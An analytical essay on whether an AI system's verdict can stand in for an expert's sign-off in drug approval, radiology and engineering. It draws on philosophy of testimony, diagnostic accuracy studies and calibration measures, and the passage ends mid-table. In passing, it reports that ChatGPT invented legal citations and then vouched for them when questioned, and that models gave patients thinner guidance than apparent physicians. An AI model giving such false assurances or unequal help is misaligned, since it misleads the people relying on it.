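# Whether an AI's Endorsement of a Claim Can Replace a Human Expert's in High-Stakes Fields

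## What does an expert's sign-off do?

In medicine, engineering, law and some other fields, people wait to act on an important claim until someone qualified has signed off on it. An official approves a drug, a radiologist signs the report on a scan, and a licensed engineer seals the drawings for a bridge. In a sign-off, a named person or body formally states that others may rely on a claim, and takes responsibility for it. The sign-off is the last step of validation, the process in which people examine a claim and accept it as fit to act on. Validation takes dozens of people and several years for a drug, but may take one doctor a few minutes for a chest X-ray.

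AI systems now judge the same kinds of claim that experts sign off on. Many of these systems are large language models, which developers train on text to produce text. A chatbot that answers questions about a medicine's side effects, for example, runs on one. An AI's verdict may well be right, but whether it can replace an expert's signature also depends on what the signature is for.

As a running example, suppose an AI system has read the whole medical literature, including the failed trials and the laboratory work on heart muscle, and reports with 95% confidence that a new heart drug lowers mortality. The manufacturer wants to sell the drug in the United States, which requires approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Does someone at the agency still have to examine the claim and sign off on it, or is the AI's conclusion enough?

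"Lowers mortality" is an imprecise claim because it doesn't specify which patients, compared with what, or over how many years. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, treats the strength of a claim and its boundary (the population or setting in which it should hold) as separate from the hypothesis itself, and argues that passing a test does not settle how much anyone may then assert. An AI's idea for a drug that survives laboratory assays has support under the conditions of those assays, but is still far from a clinically validated therapy. American drug law sets the boundary through the label, since the FDA judges whether a drug works under the conditions of use that the label gives. An expert would therefore sign off on a narrower claim, for instance that a given dose lowers deaths among adults with one form of heart failure.

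Congress also made expert judgment part of the legal standard for proving that a drug works. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance for manufacturers, quotes that standard, which requires adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, from which such experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. Even if an AI could predict what those experts would conclude, it would still be an open question who has the authority to conclude it. To approve a drug, the agency must also find that the benefits outweigh the risks, and how much risk is acceptable is partly a question of values. The running example concerns only the finding that the drug works.

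### Evidence, reliance and accountability

An expert's sign-off is evidence that a claim is true, lets people who cannot check the claim rely on it, and identifies who will answer for it. Normally one qualified person or office performs all three functions in a single act, so there is little reason to distinguish them until someone proposes having an AI perform one of them.

In a drug approval, the evidence comes from the reviewers' work on the trials. Some patients recover without treatment, some feel better because they expect to, and some doctors see the improvement they hope for. A controlled trial is designed to separate the drug's effect from these effects, and interpreting one takes judgement. The FDA gives the example of a trial in which a new drug does no worse than an older one. Both drugs may have worked, or neither may have worked in that trial, and a reviewer cannot tell which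 from the result alone.

A busy cardiologist will not redo this analysis, and her patient would not be able to. Both defer to the agency, which means they accept its verdict because of its standing or record, without checking the reasons themselves. Insurers and pharmacists do the same.

The FDA's *New Drug Applications, Abbreviated New Drug Applications, and their Supplements* (2026), a formal delegation of the commissioner's powers, sets out which officials may approve what, and so who answers for each approval. Only the director or a deputy director of the office that covers cardiology, or someone above them, may approve a heart drug with a new active molecule. The heads of the divisions below may approve new products made from known molecules. None of these officials may delegate the power further. A standing FDA policy also requires every original application for a new drug to have an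 "action package" containing all the reviews that led to the decision. The agency publishes the names of staff who took part and agreed to be identified. One such record, an FDA *Officer/Employee List*, names more than two dozen people.

A recent dispute inside the FDA shows how reliance on an approval can weaken while the trial data stay the same. Under the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher programme, the agency can approve a medicine within about a month if it judges that the medicine serves the national interest. *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by PBS, describes unresolved questions at the top of the FDA about which officials had the legal authority to sign off on these drugs. Review scientists and their immediate supervisors have nearly always made that decision. Axios' *FDA chief's bid to speed drug reviews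 hits turbulence* (2026) cites Harvard researchers who warned that the programme "could undermine trust in the FDA's approval decisions", in part because its criteria were broad and opaque. The health department then said that recommendations from the agency's center directors do not bind the people who sign, but Sutter (2026), in *US FDA CNPV Reviews Clarified*, noted that reviewers and signers could feel pressure to follow them. Some critics also feared that rushed reviews would miss safety problems, which is a concern about evidence. The concern about trust is separate, because a doctor who cannot tell who approved a drug, or on what grounds, has less reason to rely on the approval even if the drug works.

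A radiology report serves the same purpose on a smaller scale. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* makes the final report the definitive record of an examination, and the treating doctor acts on it, usually without a second reading of the images. The Canadian Association of Radiologists' *Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2025) requires the report to name the radiologist who dictated it, and asks for a clear indication if a different radiologist signs. The evidence for the report's reliability is the radiologist's training and practice. Under the US mammography rules (eCFR, *Quality standards*), a newly qualifying physician must normally have read at least 240 examinations under supervision within six months before reading alone, and must then read at least 960 every two years.

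The American College of Radiology says that care team members who are not physicians should not interpret images, even under supervision. It counts a draft as an interpretation even if only a radiologist will see it. On this view, a radiologist who signs a report is promising to have read the images personally, and signing someone else's reading does not fulfill that promise.

Engineers take a similar view, and they explain what a seal means more fully than either of the medical professions. *What a PE Says with their Signature and Stamp* (2023), a guide from the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), covers all three functions. The seal certifies that the work is competent and meets professional standards. It signals to the public and the authorities that they can consider the design safe. It also records that the engineer accepts accountability, which means having to explain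 a verdict and bear the consequences if it is wrong. An engineer who seals a faulty beam can expect to have to produce the calculations, and one who breaks the licensing rules may lose the licence. Under an Alabama rule that the law firm Baker Donelson reproduces, whoever applies the seal "accepts responsibility". That responsibility extends only to the work that the seal identifies, and NSPE (2018) recommends that the law bar anyone from altering sealed work except an engineer who notes the change and seals it again.

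NSPE requires an engineer who seals drawings to have had "responsible charge" of the work, meaning direct control and personal supervision, and holds that reviewing finished drawings is not enough. In one NSPE ethics case, a public agency asked an engineer to seal drawings that his firm had drafted and he had reviewed. Neither he nor the firm had made any engineering decisions on the project, and he told the agency that a seal would be inappropriate. South Carolina is more lenient for prototypical documents, which are standard plans meant for repeated use. An engineer there may seal such plans when others prepared them, if the engineer has reviewed them thoroughly enough to take responsibility for how they are applied.

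If an AI's verdicts on heart drugs turned out right more often than the FDA's, its report would be excellent evidence, perhaps better than an official's signature. But the AI has no licence or career to lose, so someone else would have to be accountable, and who that should be is a question of liability. If doctors can inspect a long public record of the AI's verdicts, they have grounds to defer to it, whether they treat its verdicts as testimony or as instrument readings. If the record is a trade secret, outsiders may have no good reason to believe the AI even if it is always right. Conversely, a popular chatbot can win the trust of millions of people before anyone has tested its answers.

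The obvious compromise is to have the AI judge and a person sign, but the functions of a sign-off depend on one another too much to be split this way. An engineer's seal is evidence partly because the engineer made the decisions and had something to lose by making them badly. An official who signs the AI's report on the heart drug without working through the trials gives the public someone to blame, but no further reason to think the drug works. If the official does work through the trials, that is most of the old job, and little expert time is saved.

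### How the truth of a claim comes out

How much people have to rely on an expert's signature also depends on whether anyone can find out, later or by other means, that the expert was wrong. This varies a great deal from claim to claim.

Verification means checking a claim by a procedure that does not depend on trusting whoever made it. For example, anyone who doubts that 8,633 is 89 times 97 can multiply the two numbers. A mathematical proof written in a suitable formal language can also be verified, because a program called a proof checker can test every step. The checker largely replaces the expert's name as a reason to rely on the proof, though people still have to decide whether the formal statement says what they meant. According to Li, a program or proof that passes satisfies the stated constraints, but that does not automatically make it a finding about the empirical world.

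Other claims have no such procedure, but the correct answer arrives soon and often. A radiologist calls a shadow on a mammogram suspicious, a surgeon takes a sample, and a pathologist checks it for cancer. The pathologist's finding serves as the ground truth, the answer used to score the radiologist's verdict. With enough of these cases, we can measure a radiologist's accuracy. Suppose a screening group includes 100 women with cancer and 1,000 without. A radiologist who flags 85 of the 100 has a sensitivity of 85%, the share of women with cancer who are flagged. If the same radiologist clears 900 of the 1,000, the specificity, or share of women without cancer who are cleared, is 90%. Both figures matter because a radiologist who flagged everybody would have perfect sensitivity but would not distinguish women with cancer from those without it.

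US mammography clinics have to track their results in a similar way. The mammography rules in the eCFR require an audit at least every 12 months, for each physician and for the whole group, that compares readings with pathology. At a minimum, the clinic works out how many women with positive mammograms were diagnosed with cancer within a year, how many cancers screening found per 1,000 patients, and how often readers called for further imaging. Sensitivity is not on the list, probably because it is much harder to measure. A clinic soon gets results for the women it sends for biopsy, but it learns of a cancer it missed only if the diagnosis later reaches it. The rules then require it to review the earlier images. So even in a field with good feedback, the evidence on whether a reading was correct is less complete for scans judged clear than for scans judged suspicious.

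The same stream of cases would test a reader's calibration, which is how closely their stated confidence matches how often they are right. If a well-calibrated weather forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain on a hundred different days, it should rain on about seventy of them. Nobody can judge calibration from a single forecast, so the FDA couldn't tell how far to trust the AI's 95% on the heart drug from that figure alone. It would need many of the system's earlier verdicts on drugs, along with the truth about each.

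People learn late, if at all, whether a claim about a drug is true. The FDA prefers trials that measure how patients feel, function or survive, and survival takes years to observe. Trials can instead use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as blood pressure that should predict the benefit without being one, but then there must also be evidence that the surrogate predicts survival in this case. If a patient takes the drug and lives ten more years, nobody can observe how long she would have lived without it. Trials therefore compare groups, which gives an estimate with a margin of error, for the kinds of patient who enrolled and for as long as the trial ran. Afterwards the comparison group may start taking the drug too, and researchers then lose the chance to learn its effect over twenty years.

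Whether an AI's endorsement can stand alone may depend on the kind of claim. For a checked proof, an expert's signature adds little to the evidence. For mammograms, an AI could build a track record on the same terms as a radiologist, and people could debate how good that record has to be. The case for a human signature looks strongest for the long-term benefit of a heart drug, where no mechanical check exists and the track record is sparse and slow to grow, although human experts have had to learn from the same sparse record. A single report can also contain all three kinds of claim. The AI's verdict on the heart drug might rest on statistical calculations that anyone could rerun, readings of heart scans that other tests could confirm within weeks, and a forecast of deaths prevented over decades. The FDA could accept the AI's endorsement of the calculations and still want a cardiologist to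 take responsibility for the forecast.

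## Is an AI's verdict testimony or the reading of an instrument?

A cardiologist who prescribes a newly approved heart drug relies on reviewers whose work she has not checked. Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that such reliance can be rational. He rejected the assumption, made by many theories of knowledge, that a rational person has the evidence for what she believes, and argued that most of what experts themselves know would not meet that requirement.

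On his account, a layperson has good reason to believe a claim when she has good reason to believe that an expert has good reason to believe it. Her evidence is about the expert, such as his training or his reputation among other experts. It doesn't strengthen the case for the claim itself, so a chain of people deferring to one another has to end with somebody who has evidence for the claim.

Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a short physics paper from 1983 with 99 authors. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and around 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting the data. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require. Hardwig argues that either a person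 can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence for it, or only the team as a whole knows the result.

Hardwig thinks that a layperson who accepts someone as an expert cannot rationally overrule him, though she may refuse to defer if he has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) takes from Hardwig's later paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), the view that well-placed trust depends on believing that the expert is truthful and recognises the limits of his own expertise.

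Relying on an expert's testimony raises questions about the expert's character, and it isn't obvious how to ask them about an AI that has read every cardiology trial. The AI has no colleagues to cover for, although the company that trained it may well have a stake in the answer. We could treat its verdict as testimony, like a colleague's opinion, or as something closer to a thermometer reading. The choice affects what must be true before anyone should rely on the verdict.

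### Taking responsibility for a claim

*Telling as Inviting to Trust* (Hinchman, 2005) argues that telling someone something is an invitation to trust. In the paper's example, a woman tells a man that it is noon, and he does not take her word for it. She is entitled to feel slighted, unless he has some other reason for doubt, such as having seen her bang her watch against a lamp-post. She would have much less to complain about if he had only overheard her telling someone else the time. When she tells him directly, she takes on part of the responsibility for what he then believes, and if anyone challenges him, he can go back to her and demand her reasons. *Getting Told and Being Believed* (Moran, 2005) similarly holds that a speaker makes her words a reason for belief by assuming responsibility for their truth.

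Philosophers call this the assurance view of testimony. Its defenders say that an assurance, unlike ordinary evidence, can't be given by accident. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, a fingerprint in an ice cream shop is evidence that someone was there whether or not he meant to leave it.

The assurance view fits a sign-off well. An engineer who seals a drawing invites the public to trust it and undertakes to produce the calculations if asked. A chatbot can also give reasons for its verdict on request, but it cannot be at fault if those reasons are bad. Marchal and colleagues note that some philosophers also deny that AI systems have justified beliefs or intend to communicate anything. If those philosophers are right, then on the assurance view an AI cannot, strictly speaking, tell anyone that a drug works, and its report is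 only evidence, like a fingerprint.

The developer could supply the assurance by vouching for the system, or a hospital could by vouching for its use on the wards. But they would be vouching for the system in general, usually without having looked at the heart drug.

How much is lost without an assurance depends on whether assurances make claims more likely to be true. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey doubts that they do. In her counterexample, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open while a stranger eavesdrops. The stranger knows as much about your friend as you do and is just as good at spotting a lie. Your friend assured you, not the stranger, yet the stranger seems to have equally good grounds for believing the shop is open.

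*The Epistemology of Testimonial Trust* sets out, and tries to escape, a dilemma for defenders of the assurance view who try to say when a speaker's assurance gives a listener reason to believe. If an unreliable speaker's assurance can do so, trust seems to create reasons out of nothing. If the speaker must be reliable, the reason seems to come entirely from the speaker's reliability.

Some philosophers take a middle position, that a speaker stakes her reputation on a claim and the listener has reason to believe it because he can see what she stands to lose. Someone who overhears the claim can see that too, and so has the same reason to believe it. This seems the most plausible account of why an engineer's seal is evidence. On this account, accountability is one more sign of reliability, and a good enough track record could replace it.

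The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describe an argument that a listener who was told something false gains a right to complain against the speaker. The eavesdropper, however, has no such right, and neither does a patient who relied on an AI for which nobody took responsibility, though she may have had excellent grounds for believing its verdict.

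### Relying on a record

A nurse trusts a thermometer because thermometers of that kind have been right before, even if she doesn't know how it works. Nobody expects it to take responsibility for the reading. Philosophers called reliabilists generalise from such cases and hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Alvin Goldman, who developed the theory, compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. One good cup might be luck, but if it came from a reliable machine, the next is likely to be good too.

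In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) answer an objection from opacity by applying reliabilism to computer simulations, a view they call computational reliabilism. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person if she does not know all the steps that bear on whether its result is justified, and essentially opaque if human limits make it impossible for her to know them all. A large simulation runs through far more steps than anyone could follow in a lifetime. If a result is justified only when somebody can survey the steps that led to it, nobody is justified in believing the output of a large simulation or a neural network.

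Durán and Formanek reply that the grounds for trust can lie outside the process. They name four sources:

- tests of whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match measurements of the real world
- agreement between models built in different ways
- the history of earlier successes and failures
- expert knowledge

As an example of agreement between models, they cite two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other populations linked by travel. Because both gave similar results, the forecast is less likely to be a quirk of either design. They rank expert knowledge as a rather weak source because one expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic.

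The tests might be unreliable too. A simulation that depends on random numbers is unreliable if its generator is faulty, and whoever checked the generator may have made a mistake. Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek require someone to show that a reliable process is reliable, because scientists in practice have to defend their methods of checking. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of checks ends, whereas Hardwig's chain of experts ends with a person who has the evidence. In practice, a chain of tests probably ends when people in the field stop asking for more, which is also how most human expertise gets accepted.

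Durán and Karin Jongsma extended the argument to medicine in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). According to Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), they hold that trust in AI depends on the reliability of its outputs and need not require transparency. This seems right for a system that reads mammograms, where a track record builds up quickly. It is harder to apply to the heart drug. A simulation usually implements equations that scientists wrote down, so they can check the program against those equations. A large language model does not implement a stated theory of the heart, so trust in it has to depend more on its track record.

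An AI's track record also depends on which cases are counted. An AI could be right about 95% of all drugs but much less often about drugs with a new mechanism, so a doctor who wants to know about one new drug has to decide which figure applies.

She must also be able to see the record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a driver who hears about one road from Rebecca, who is reliable, and about another from Umar, who is not. The driver has no reason to trust one more than the other, so it seems wrong to say, as some reliabilists must, that the driver is justified in believing Rebecca but not Umar.

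When deciding whether a claim is true, it is best to treat an AI's verdict as an instrument reading, and therefore to require a relevant and public track record. But unlike a thermometer, a chatbot answers in fluent, confident prose, which readers tend to take as a sign of credibility, as they might with a human witness.

### What a good record leaves out

In a 2026 account, Marchal and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ask for more than accuracy from an AI source. They want it to show competence in its domain, expose its claims to refutation, and behave as an intellectually honest person would, for instance by admitting what it does not know. To expose its endorsement of the heart drug to refutation, an AI would have to show what evidence it used, how it weighed conflicting trials, and what finding would overturn its conclusion. Marchal and colleagues add that human experts owe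 much of their credibility to institutions such as peer review and penalties for dishonesty, and that AI sources will need equivalents. They suggest secure digital credentials that identify a system and its developer, and logs of what AI systems tell one another.

This conflicts with computational reliabilism, which was meant to work without access to the reasoning. It also has a practical problem, which Marchal and colleagues acknowledge. The explanations current models give of themselves can be plausible stories about answers they had already reached. Such a story is a poor guide to how the system works, but it may still be useful. If it cites three trials, a cardiologist can read them and judge whether they support the conclusion, however the AI reached it.

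Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, assume accuracy and add three conditions, none of which can make up for a failure in another. The system must signal the limits of its competence, let users inspect and contest its output, and avoid discounting the knowledge of particular groups.

*Mata v. Avianca* illustrates the need to signal limits. Two American lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it said they were. He treated the chatbot as a witness who could vouch for its earlier statement, but the second answer came from the same source as the first and was no better supported.

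For inspection, they cite a test of three legal research tools that link their answers to sources. The tested versions gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Some of those answers cited a real case that did not support the point, an error a lawyer can catch only by reading the case. For the last condition, they use IatroBench, a set of medical scenarios in which researchers kept the clinical facts fixed and changed who seemed to be asking. All five models in that comparison gave fuller guidance when the question appeared to come from a physician. In one example, a psychiatrist got detailed advice on safely reducing a dose, while a patient with the same problem got a generic referral.

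A reliabilist could object that these conditions either predict accuracy, in which case a good record already reflects them, or are irrelevant to whether the verdict is true. The objection has some force against the third condition, which is partly about fairness, although IatroBench also shows that a record compiled from doctors' questions may not carry over to patients. The objection is weaker against the first condition, because a record gives an average and a doctor has to decide about one drug. If the system reliably flags the cases it can't judge well, she learns something that the average doesn't show.

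### Whether to keep one's own reasons

Suppose the AI has an excellent record and endorses the heart drug. The cardiologist has doubts because the proposed mechanism seems implausible to her and two of her patients did badly on a similar drug. What should she do with those doubts?

Jäger (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, states the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's preemption thesis, which says that on learning that an authority believes something, the rational response is to adopt the belief and replace all one's earlier reasons with the fact that the authority believes it. Lange calls the version for machines AI preemptionism. It would have a cardiologist set aside her own reasons and adopt the AI's verdict. The main argument for it concerns track records. If the AI is right more often than the cardiologist, then whenever she departs from its verdict because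 of her own view, she is more likely to introduce an error than to correct one.

Jäger objects that the preemption thesis gives odd results when a person already agrees with the authority. A cardiologist who has worked out from the trials that a drug works, and then hears that the AI concurs, would have to discard her own reasons and believe it only on the AI's word, so she would understand less than before. Outrageous advice poses another problem. If a doctor whose advice has always been sound tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day, the patient should stop treating him as an authority, but she needs some judgement of her own to see that. Defenders of preemption can allow for this. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends a narrower version that lets a layperson rationally disagree with an authority in a limited range of cases.

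Lange argues that the standard objections to deferring to an authority are more serious when the authority is a machine. An authority may have missed something the layperson knows, and users who have repeatedly seen an AI succeed may assume it has already considered everything. People can become trapped in a community that trusts the wrong sources, and an AI that also selects what they read may make this harder to notice. Someone who sets aside her own reasons in favor of an expert's usually learns some of the expert's reasons, but an opaque system may give her only an answer.

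His alternative is a total evidence view, on which the AI's verdict joins the user's other reasons instead of replacing them. In practice she defers by default, and withholds or reconsiders her deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or makes recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
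- She has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

This gives the human a job that does not require being more accurate than the machine. Somebody has to notice that the heart drug is the first of its class, or that a key trial was retracted last week. Lange thinks few current systems meet his standard for deference, although some narrow medical imaging tools come close.

This view also has weaknesses. Someone who defers except in four situations is not really weighing all her evidence, and looks more like a preemptionist with a list of exceptions. The exception for independent reasons is easy to abuse, since people who disagree with an authority usually think they have noticed something it missed. Hardwig would say that a layperson cannot judge whether her own objection is any good and must leave that to the expert. A cardiologist is better placed to judge, but if the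 AI has processed the entire literature, she will often not know what it took into account. Experiments are needed to find out whether doctors can, in practice, tell good reasons for overruling an AI from bad ones.

### When the doctor and the AI disagree

A simple calculation shows what is right about each view. Suppose an AI and a doctor both judge whether each of 1,000 drugs works, and 500 do. The AI is right 95% of the time and the doctor 80%, and each is as accurate on drugs that work as on drugs that don't. Their errors are independent, so the doctor is no more likely to be wrong about a drug when the AI is wrong about it.

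The AI and the doctor are then both right about 760 drugs (0.95 × 0.80 × 1,000) and both wrong about 10. Only the AI is right about 190, and only the doctor is right about 40. They disagree about 230 drugs, and the AI is right about 190 of those, or 83%. They agree about 770, and are right about 760 of those, or 99%.

The track-record argument is strong here. A doctor who always follows the AI is right about 950 drugs. If she overruled it in a random half of their disagreements, she would be right about only 875. To have good reason to overrule it, she would need to be more than 95% sure on grounds independent of the AI's. She might be that sure if she knew the main trial was fraudulent.

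But someone who ignores the doctor's opinion will be 95% confident in every verdict, when they should be 83% confident if the doctor disagrees with the AI and 99% confident if she agrees. An agency that requires 90% confidence would approve a drug on the AI's word alone, but should hesitate once it learns that the doctor disagrees. The 230 disagreements also include 40 of the AI's 50 errors, so a further reviewer who saw only those drugs might catch most of the AI's mistakes. Lange's list misses this because a doctor who is right 80% of the time is not an authority comparable to the AI, so her disagreement alone would not trigger a further review.

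The advice to side with the AI also depends on the assumption that half the drugs work. If only 100 of the 1,000 did, the AI would say yes and the doctor no for 19 drugs that work and 36 that don't. The doctor would be right in most of those cases, even though she is less accurate overall. Across all their disagreements, the AI would still be right 83% of the time, because it would nearly always be right when it said no and she said yes.

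The other large assumption is that the errors are independent. A doctor and an AI that both learned from the same misleading trials may well make the same mistakes, so their errors would be correlated. In the table, half of the drugs again work, and the AI and the doctor stay at 95% and 80%.

| Errors | Both right | Only AI right | Only doctor right | Both wrong | AI right when they disagree | Right when they agree |
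|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 760 | 190 | 40 | 10 | 83% | 99% |
| Partly shared | 780 | 170 | 20 | 30 | 89% | 96% |
| Shared as far as possible | 800 | 150 | 0 | 50 | 100% | 94% |

As the overlap grows, the doctor has less reason to overrule the AI, and her agreement is less reassuring. In the bottom row, her agreement slightly lowers the probability that the AI is right, because she agrees with all of its mistakes but only 84% of its correct verdicts. The doctor's accuracy and the AI's accuracy each stay the same across all three rows, so finding out what her opinion adds requires scoring both of them on the same cases.

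## How often are AI systems right, and do they know when they are wrong?

The 95% and 80% in that comparison are invented. Researchers have measured real figures for some tasks, but the results depend heavily on which cases they chose and which humans they tested alongside the machine. Some of the best recent figures come from medical diagnosis.

### Accuracy on simulated patients

On 22 October 2026, *Science* published a Microsoft study of the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which the company announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). In the study, a doctor or an AI works step by step through exercises made from written case reports. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, explains the procedure.

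Each case opens with a few sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI can then ask questions, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, has the full file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If the file has no result for a test, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic one, because replying "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the one in the file and counts it as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment.

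Inside MAI-DxO, one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, and one argues against the panel's current diagnosis. The other two monitor costs and check the panel's work. *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, retells a case from the study in which this setup helped. A patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 working alone focused on nerve disease, ordered a string of tests and attributed the symptoms to several causes. MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with an earlier gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test, and diagnosed scurvy.

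ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On 325 more typical cases from emergency department records, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians without reference materials scored 22% on the hard cases. Since reference materials helped physicians a lot, part of the AI's advantage probably comes from the amount of text it was trained on.

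The simulation was fairly reliable when doctors checked it. In the 2025 version, doctors read 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and found none that gave away the diagnosis. When the automated judge disagreed with human graders, it was usually too strict.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Nori and colleagues point out that none of the journal patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so they could not measure false positives. A system that tends to find disease in healthy people would score no worse on those cases. In the terms used for mammograms, the study gives some evidence about sensitivity and almost none about specificity, which matters a great deal when most patients have nothing serious.

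A doctor had also already examined the patient. The AI read about a swollen tonsil only after that doctor had looked down the throat and decided the swelling was worth recording. The correct answers came from hospitals too, so the 83% measures how often the AI matched what doctors with access to the real patient eventually worked out. The doctors it competed against, 17 primary care physicians and four hospital generalists in the 2025 version, would not normally handle such cases alone and might well have referred many of these patients to a specialist. EconoTimes notes that the published study did not include specialist teams either, and did not establish whether patients would end up healthier.

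Microsoft plans to test some of this with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Real patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who independently evaluate the same patients. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes the first task as triage in the emergency waiting room, where false alarms will matter, unlike in earlier tests.

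epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises a *Science* paper in which OpenAI's o1, by then an old model, outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks that included real emergency department cases. But HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports on a *JAMA Network Open* study which found that language models were much better at naming the final diagnosis than at producing a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that might explain the symptoms. Doctors use this list to record their uncertainty, so if a model is good at the final diagnosis but weaker at the alternatives, its accuracy may be a poor guide to how well it can tell when it might be wrong.

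### A research agent, statement by statement

Judging a drug from the literature is more like writing a scientific report than diagnosing a patient, and there is an audit of Kosmos, an AI that writes such reports. Kosmos is a research agent, meaning it carries out long tasks by itself. A scientist gives it a dataset and an objective, and it runs for up to 12 hours, reading about 1,500 papers and writing about 42,000 lines of analysis code. Its reports cite a paper or a piece of code for every statement.

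Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to mark each as supported or refuted. The experts had to reproduce the analysis or search the literature themselves, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They marked 79.4% of the statements as supported, but the rate varied by type of statement. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

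| Kind of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

For the heart drug, "this trial enrolled 4,000 patients" would be a literature statement, a pooled estimate of the death rate would be data analysis, and "the drug lowers mortality" would be a synthesis. Kosmos did worst on syntheses, which are the statements the FDA most needs. But the sample included only 19 of them, so the result is compatible with a true accuracy rate anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

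The audit was also lenient in that an expert could mark a literature statement as supported by finding a paper that agreed with it, even if the paper was wrong. Several of the people who ran the audit, including its senior authors, work for Edison Scientific, the company behind Kosmos, and they picked the three reports as representative.

A separate audit, *When AI Does Science* (2025), tested three of Kosmos's hypotheses in radiation biology by comparing each with results from random genes. One hypothesis was supported, as the gene CDO1 stood out clearly from the random ones. A 12-gene signature had a modest effect but missed the threshold for a discovery. A correlation that Kosmos had presented as interesting did not stand out from the random results. Three hypotheses are too few for a reliable estimate of the error rate, but the audit shows how a claim can be statistically correct and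 still mean nothing, because almost any set of genes would have given the same result.

Both audits date from November 2025, and newer agents may well do better. But a better average wouldn't tell readers which statements are wrong. If a fifth of the statements in a report are wrong, and a conclusion depends on five of them, all five will be true only about a third of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Readers need a confidence figure for each statement that they can take at face value.

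### Measuring calibration

The most direct way to check such figures is a reliability diagram. An evaluator sorts a source's past claims into groups by stated confidence and finds what share of each group was true. The diagram plots that share on the vertical axis against the group's average confidence on the horizontal axis. A perfectly calibrated source has all its points on the diagonal, and an overconfident one has points below it.

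Suppose an AI endorses 100 claims about drugs, each with 95% confidence, and 80 turn out to be true. On a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence, these claims appear as a single point 15 percentage points below the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, ignoring its direction, and averages the gaps with a weight for the size of the group:

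ECE = Σ (claims in group ÷ all claims) × |average confidence − share true|

Here there is one group, so the ECE is 0.15. Suppose the AI also endorses 300 other claims at 70%, and 210 of them are true. That group has no gap, so the ECE over all 400 claims falls to 100/400 × 0.15, or about 0.04. But the AI is exactly as overconfident as before about the claims it endorses at 95%, which are the ones an agency would act on.

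The Brier score is computed without grouping the claims. It is the average of (p − y)² over all claims, where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A perfect score is 0. In the example, each of the 80 true claims contributes (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 and each of the 20 false ones contributes (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025, so the average is 0.1825. If the AI had stated 80% for every claim, the score would have been 0.16. The difference of 0.0225 is due entirely to overconfidence, and equals the square of the 15-point gap between the AI's stated confidence and its accuracy (0.15²).

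If 80% of claims are true, an AI that states 80% confidence in every claim is perfectly calibrated. It is not much use, though, because it reports only this base rate. A weather forecaster could do the same by announcing the yearly average chance of rain every morning. The table compares three sources on the same 100 claims, for an agency that approves any claim with at least 90% confidence.

| Source | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | Approved | False claims approved |
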